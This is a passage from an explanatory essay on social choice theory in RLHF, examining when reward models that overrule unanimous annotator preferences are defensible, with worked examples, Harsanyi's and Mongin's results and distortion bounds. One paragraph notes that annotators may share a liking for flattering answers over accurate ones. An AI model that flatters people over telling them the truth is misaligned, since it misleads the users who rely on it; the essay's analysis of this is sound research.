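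If each man decides about his own reading, nobody reading beats the prude reading, and the other man reading beats nobody reading. But both men prefer the prude reading to the other man reading, which completes a cycle. Someone who cares about personal rights may therefore want to overrule a unanimous preference. This doesn't support the reversals in the earlier examples, because they protect nobody's private choices.

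### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing compromise

A more specific charge is that a reversal doesn't help the voters reach a compromise. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi considered a group that, like each of its members, chooses between gambles by maximising expected utility. He proved that if the group shares every unanimous preference and indifference, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights. The earlier result about non-negative combinations of weight vectors is the version of this theorem for linear rewards.

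A linear reward that reverses a unanimous pair cannot be a weighted sum of the voters' utilities with non-negative weights. A weighted sum can heavily favour one group, but it makes some voters worse off only by making others better off. A reward outside this family can lead to outcomes that are worse for everyone.

Reinforcement learning can produce such an outcome. Suppose the starting model's responses are normally distributed in feature space, with equal variance in every direction. The optimal policy then has the same distribution with its centre moved in the direction of θ. The Kullback-Leibler penalty depends only on how far the centre moves, so moving it the same distance in another direction gives the same penalty.

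In the four-response example with two opposed groups, the fitted weights approach (0.355, 0.165), so a shift of length 1 moves the centre by (0.91, 0.42). Both groups prefer the shift of the same length with the two numbers swapped, (0.42, 0.91). The table shows how much each shift changes the groups' average utility.

| Shift of length 1 | Larger group | Smaller group | Average per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
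| Along the fitted weights, (0.91, 0.42) | 1.75 | −0.91 | 0.86 |
| The same numbers swapped, (0.42, 0.91) | 2.24 | −0.42 | 1.35 |
| Along the average of the voters' weights, (0.24, 0.97) | 2.18 | −0.24 | 1.37 |
| Along the smaller group's weights, (−1, 0) | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.33 |

For these normally distributed responses, an improvement of this kind exists whenever θ reverses a unanimous direction, because reflecting θ in that direction keeps its length and raises every voter's utility. But if the reward is a weighted sum of the voters' utilities with non-negative weights, no policy with the same penalty can make everyone better off, whatever the starting model, because such a policy would have a higher weighted sum and optimisation would have produced it instead.

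The last row of the table limits what this argument proves. The smaller group's own weights lower average utility even though they satisfy PO perfectly, while the fitted weights raise it despite violating PO. PO rules out mutual losses but does not ensure fairness or a high average. The averages also depend on the lengths of the voters' weight vectors, which cannot be inferred from comparisons, although the second shift is better than the first for both groups whatever those lengths are.

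A defender can also point out that developers do not know the voters' weight vectors and need a restricted model to score new responses. Halpern and colleagues observe that the restriction that allows a reward to generalise can also break the guarantees of the underlying voting rule. But the average of the voters' weights is also a linear reward, and it generalises just as well. The difficulty is learning such a reward from comparisons, and minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is only one way to try.

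### Comparisons as readings of one truth

The argument from Harsanyi assumes that labels express what voters value. If labels are instead noisy measurements of one correct reward, overruling a unanimous preference can be statistically sound. Suppose two responses have true rewards that differ by 0.2, and five annotators compare them independently under the Bradley-Terry model. Each picks the better response with probability 0.55. They unanimously pick the better response 5.0% of the time and the worse one 1.8% of the time.

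Unanimity among the five therefore favours the chosen response by odds of only 2.7 to 1. If comparisons of other responses, combined through the shared features, favour the opposite order by 10 to 1, a statistician should rank the rejected response higher. One reason to use a linear reward is that it pools evidence in this way.

Overruling five annotators who agree is much harder to justify when each is reasonably reliable. If each is right 70% of the time, their agreement favours the chosen response by 69 to 1. So noise justifies reversing a unanimous preference mainly on pairs that annotators can barely tell apart, and only when there are few labels.

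The fitted model's predictions can show when this defence fails. In the four-response example with ε = 0.01, the model predicts that c' wins 49.97% of comparisons with c. If that were right, three voters would all choose c' about one time in eight, so their agreement would not be surprising. Thirty voters would all choose it about one time in a billion. If all thirty do choose it, either they do not share one reward or the model cannot represent it.

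Whether violating unanimous preferences is a defect or an acceptable trade-off may depend on the prompt. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on "epistemic democracy", in which people vote to settle questions of fact, as a reason to expect more accurate feedback from diverse groups. This reasoning applies better to comparing two proofs than to comparing two jokes. Where values differ, Ge and colleagues think axioms may be the better guide.

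Annotators can also share a bias. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) mentions preferences for flattering text and for long answers. If all the annotators prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, reversing the pair improves the reward. But the Bradley-Terry loss cannot distinguish agreement that comes from bias from other agreement. It tends to reverse pairs with short difference vectors or rare directions. If length is a prominent feature, pairs that reflect a shared liking for length would have long difference vectors, so the loss would tend not to reverse them.

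### Small gaps and margins

The reversed gaps in the examples are often tiny. At ε = 0.01, the reward of c is only 0.0012 above that of c'. With a temperature τ of 0.25, this changes the odds between them by about 0.5%, which no user would notice. Halpern and colleagues warn that policy training can magnify small errors in the reward, but this gap would double the odds only if τ fell below 0.002.

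Dai and Fleisig's own definition of unanimity imposes a requirement only when every voter in the population values a above b by more than a fixed margin. The learned reward must then do so too. The definition also covers responses and voters outside the data.

With a margin of 0.1, the pair c' and c no longer counts as a violation, since both groups value the difference at only 0.01. The fitted reward still fails the test because it also ranks unseen responses such as (−1, 1) below c, although both groups value them far more than c. The size of the reversed gap in the training data is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

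The margin also makes the test depend on the scale of the weights. The average of the voters' weight vectors always passes, because an average of numbers above the margin is also above it. Half that average gives the same ranking but can fail. Developers can learn the directions of the voters' weight vectors from noiseless comparisons, but not their lengths, so they would have to decide what a difference of 0.1 means for each voter.

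### When unanimity is rare or accidental

PO applies only to unanimous pairs, and which pairs are unanimous depends strongly on the number of voters. The table gives the chance that independently sampled voters all agree on a pair when 95% of the population prefers one response and when the population is evenly split.

| Voters sampled | All choose the response that 95% prefer | All agree on an evenly split pair |
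|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 25% |
| 5 | 77% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 21% | Below one in a hundred million |
| 100 | 0.6% | Practically zero |

With three voters, many pairs can be unanimous by chance. If everyone truly agrees on a tenth of all pairs and the population is evenly split on the rest, only 31% of the pairs that look unanimous to three voters reflect real agreement. The share rises to 64% with five voters and 98% with ten. With a hundred voters, unanimity almost never arises by chance, but a single dissenter removes the unanimity constraint from a pair that nearly everyone orders the same way.

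A rule such as LCPO protects a preference held by all 100 voters, but treats a preference held by 99 of them the same as one held by 51. This is a strong argument against relying on PO as a sufficient safeguard.

Lowering the threshold from unanimity to 90% does not solve the problem. Suppose ten equal groups rank ten responses in the same circular order, each starting from a different response. Nine groups out of ten then prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and so on, until nine out of ten prefer the tenth to the first. No ranking can respect all ten of these majorities. Unanimous preferences never conflict when each voter's ranking is consistent, which is a good reason to treat them separately.

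Rarity is a weaker argument in defence of the Bradley-Terry fit. Let g be the reward of a minus the reward of b, and suppose everyone prefers a but the fit gives b the higher reward. If n voters now switch to b and no other labels change, the total loss increases by

n[ln(1 + e^g) − ln(1 + e^(−g))] = ng.

This extra term penalises a large g, so it can only lower the fitted gap or leave it unchanged. The fit will therefore also reverse the pair if 99% or 90% of voters prefer a. A violation of PO shows that, with the other labels fixed, no majority on that pair would be large enough to prevent the reversal, so the property is informative about a training method even if its training data contain no unanimous pairs.

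### Agreement for opposed reasons

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for a kind of agreement that deserves less respect, in which people prefer the same option because their differences in belief offset their differences in values.

Suppose a town asks a chatbot whether to build a bypass. Response a recommends building it, and response b recommends not building it. The shopkeepers want more visitors and are 90% sure that a bypass would bring them, while the residents want fewer and are 90% sure that it would keep them away. Each group gains 1 if visitor numbers move the way it wants, loses 1 if they move the other way, and pays 0.2 towards the bypass if it is built.

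Both groups expect a benefit of 0.6 from building, so everyone prefers a. But visitor numbers can move in only one direction, so only one group can be right. That group gains 0.8, the other loses 1.2, and together they are 0.4 worse off than without the road. If they pooled their information and settled on even odds, each would expect to lose 0.2 and everyone would prefer b.

Harsanyi's theorem does not cover cases like this, because it assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Mongin proved that when people differ sufficiently in both beliefs and values, a group that maximises expected utility generally cannot respect every unanimous preference unless it adopts one person's preferences.

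Agreement for different reasons is not always spurious. In the four-response example, the larger group prefers c' to c because it values the second feature, while the smaller group wants less of the first. Neither group has to be mistaken, and choosing c' benefits both.

The Bradley-Terry fit cannot distinguish genuine from spurious unanimity, because a label records only the choice. Asking annotators about facts and values separately would address spurious unanimity better than relying on the fit to reverse unanimous preferences, since those reversals occur for unrelated reasons. The worry is also smaller when the voters are written principles. If one judge model applies both helpfulness and harmlessness, it uses the same factual beliefs for both, so conflicting beliefs are unlikely to explain why the two judgments agree.

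### Whether a lower loss means higher welfare

Accepting reversals as a trade-off makes most sense if a closer fit to the other comparisons benefits the voters. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, examine how well training on comparisons serves average utility. Each voter in their model assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). When β is large, voters nearly always choose the response they value more. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. This ratio is taken for the worst-case population and assumes unlimited data.

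They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains a policy to do as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons against any rival policy. The bounds below describe growth for large β.

| Method | No limit on changes to the policy | Policy must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | At least exponential in β |
| NLHF | About β/2 | About β/2 |
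| Any method, with one comparison per voter | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

If the sampling of one response in a comparison depends on the other, RLHF's distortion in the last column can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β.

A simple example shows where the β/2 comes from. Let β be 10, with 100 responses. One per cent of voters value a response x at 1 and the rest of the responses at 0. The other 99% value x at 0 and every other response at about 0.002. The 1% nearly always choose x, while the 99% choose against it only slightly more than half the time, so x wins exactly half of its comparisons. Comparisons between any two of the other responses are also evenly split.

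The average utility of x is 0.01, five times that of any other response, but this difference does not appear in the comparisons. Equal rewards for all 100 responses minimise the Bradley-Terry loss. Raising the reward of x would increase both the loss and average utility, so in this population a closer fit makes the voters worse off. No other method could do reliably better with these data, since any of the 100 responses could have been the one with the highest average utility.

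The PO theorems assume that voters always choose the response they value more, which makes the problem worse because the resulting labels contain no information about how strongly anyone feels. Gölz and colleagues note that distortion then grows at least with the square root of the number of responses, even for randomised voting rules. Noise in individual choices helps because people make fewer mistakes when they care more.

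These results weaken the trade-off defence but do not show that PO improves welfare. RLHF has high distortion in this model even though every response has its own score, which keeps unanimous pairs in order when the data are complete. The upper bound of order β² also assumes separate scores, so it does not cover the linear models in which reversals occur.

### Average reward and what unanimous labels reveal

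Shirali and colleagues also arrive at a weighted sum, but by a different argument from Harsanyi's. In the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to all of one type's rewards does not change that type's choices, so a method of combining the types should give the same ranking after such a change. Maximising the lowest reward fails this test. If type A assigns two responses rewards of 1 and 2, and type B assigns them 3 and 0, the first response has the higher minimum. Adding 5 to both of B's rewards gives the second response the higher minimum.

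Under weak technical conditions, they prove that only a weighted sum plus a constant passes in general, and they regard the average as the natural choice. The average reward satisfies PO, so welfare in this sense is no reason to aim for a reversal, although a reversal might be excusable as a side effect of learning from poor information. Poor information is a serious problem here, because they also prove that comparisons from anonymous annotators are not enough to identify the ranking by average reward.

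One of their examples has three equally common types of user, who assign summaries the following rewards.

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others, so DPO favours it. Shirali and colleagues found a similar mismatch in survey data. They estimated the rewards of Republicans, Democrats and other respondents from 5,101 answers to a question about buying an electric vehicle. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but "not too likely" had the highest Borda count. A moderate change in how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner.

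If every type labels every pair, a loss that learns the average reward does exist, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent loss for training the policy directly can use the others. The reason unanimous labels are so useful is that σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t. If the reward gaps of the types are g₁, ..., gₖ and their labels are independent, the odds that all choose the first response rather than all choosing the second are

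e^(g₁) × ... × e^(gₖ) = e^(g₁ + ... + gₖ).

The exponent is the number of types times the average gap. For the short summary against the medium one, the gaps are −1, 3 and −1, which add up to 1. The three types unanimously choose the short summary 6.9% of the time and the medium one 2.5% of the time. The pooled labels slightly favour the medium summary, but 73% of the unanimous outcomes favour the short one, which has the higher average reward.

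In this model, agreement between different types contains information about welfare that pooling obscures. Using that information leaves more than 90% of the comparisons in the example unused and requires developers to know each annotator's type. Halpern and colleagues describe a less wasteful possibility, in which two comparisons from each annotator can reveal the distribution of voter types under mild structural conditions. Developers could then optimise any measure of welfare they chose.

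### Unanimity as a condition on policies

Users see the policy's responses, not the rewards. Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model with good properties need not produce a policy that shares them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly applies Pareto efficiency to policies, so that if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy should favour it.

RLHF without a penalty for leaving the starting model reportedly meets this condition, as does NLHF. Both results assume that the model is free to match the preference data. The condition must allow ties, because RLHF without a penalty puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda count and gives every other response probability zero.

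A policy that picks a voter at random and returns that voter's favourite response is also Pareto efficient. It gives each response a probability equal to the share of voters who rank it first, while RLHF puts all the probability on one response even when voters are almost evenly divided. Policies can therefore all respect unanimity yet treat minorities very differently.

With the usual penalty, the starting model can keep the better response less likely, as it did under DPO. If a is the better response and the starting model is k times as likely to produce b, the trained policy makes a more likely than b only if

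reward of a − reward of b > τ ln k.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues object that the penalty leaves the policy partway between the reward-maximising policy and a pretrained model that lacks alignment guarantees.

A policy that still favours b does not necessarily violate PO, because raw probabilities also depend on length and phrasing. The exact wording of a long answer is usually far less probable than that of a short one, and a good answer's probability may be split among many paraphrases. A better test is whether training raises the probability of a by a larger factor than that of b. The optimal policy passes this test exactly when the reward orders the pair correctly. The starting model can therefore make the policy favour b even when the reward is correct, but it does not cause the reversals in the theorems.

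### How far the researchers go

Ge and colleagues criticise current practice, but they describe their results as theoretical and say they did not set out to outperform existing RLHF methods. They offer the axioms as a way to examine and compare methods. Halpern and colleagues are firmer about what a violation of PO means, but the two papers share four authors, so their agreement is not independent support.

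Conitzer and colleagues argue for social choice methods in general. They say that fitting one reward to data from diverse sources amounts to "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation", and they want developers to decide openly who gives feedback and how to combine it. On this view, a reversal is objectionable partly because it happens without anyone choosing or noticing it. That objection would not apply to a developer who overruled annotators for a stated reason, such as a shared bias.

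Dai and Fleisig are more cautious about axioms, which they treat as one of three ways to evaluate a reward model, alongside distortion and accuracy on new data. They argue that the properties worth having depend greatly on the context. They also separate combining preferences from generalising to new responses. A reversal in a linear model involves both, because the model combines the voters' labels by fitting one set of weights, which it also uses to score every other response.

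Hollender and Kraiczy call PO a minimal requirement, but they leave open how much a guarantee should depend on which comparisons occur often. A developer might reasonably accept errors in directions that users' requests almost never involve, and insist on PO in the rest. Rebalancing the data towards even coverage would then protect some preferences that hardly matter in use, and might reduce accuracy on common requests.
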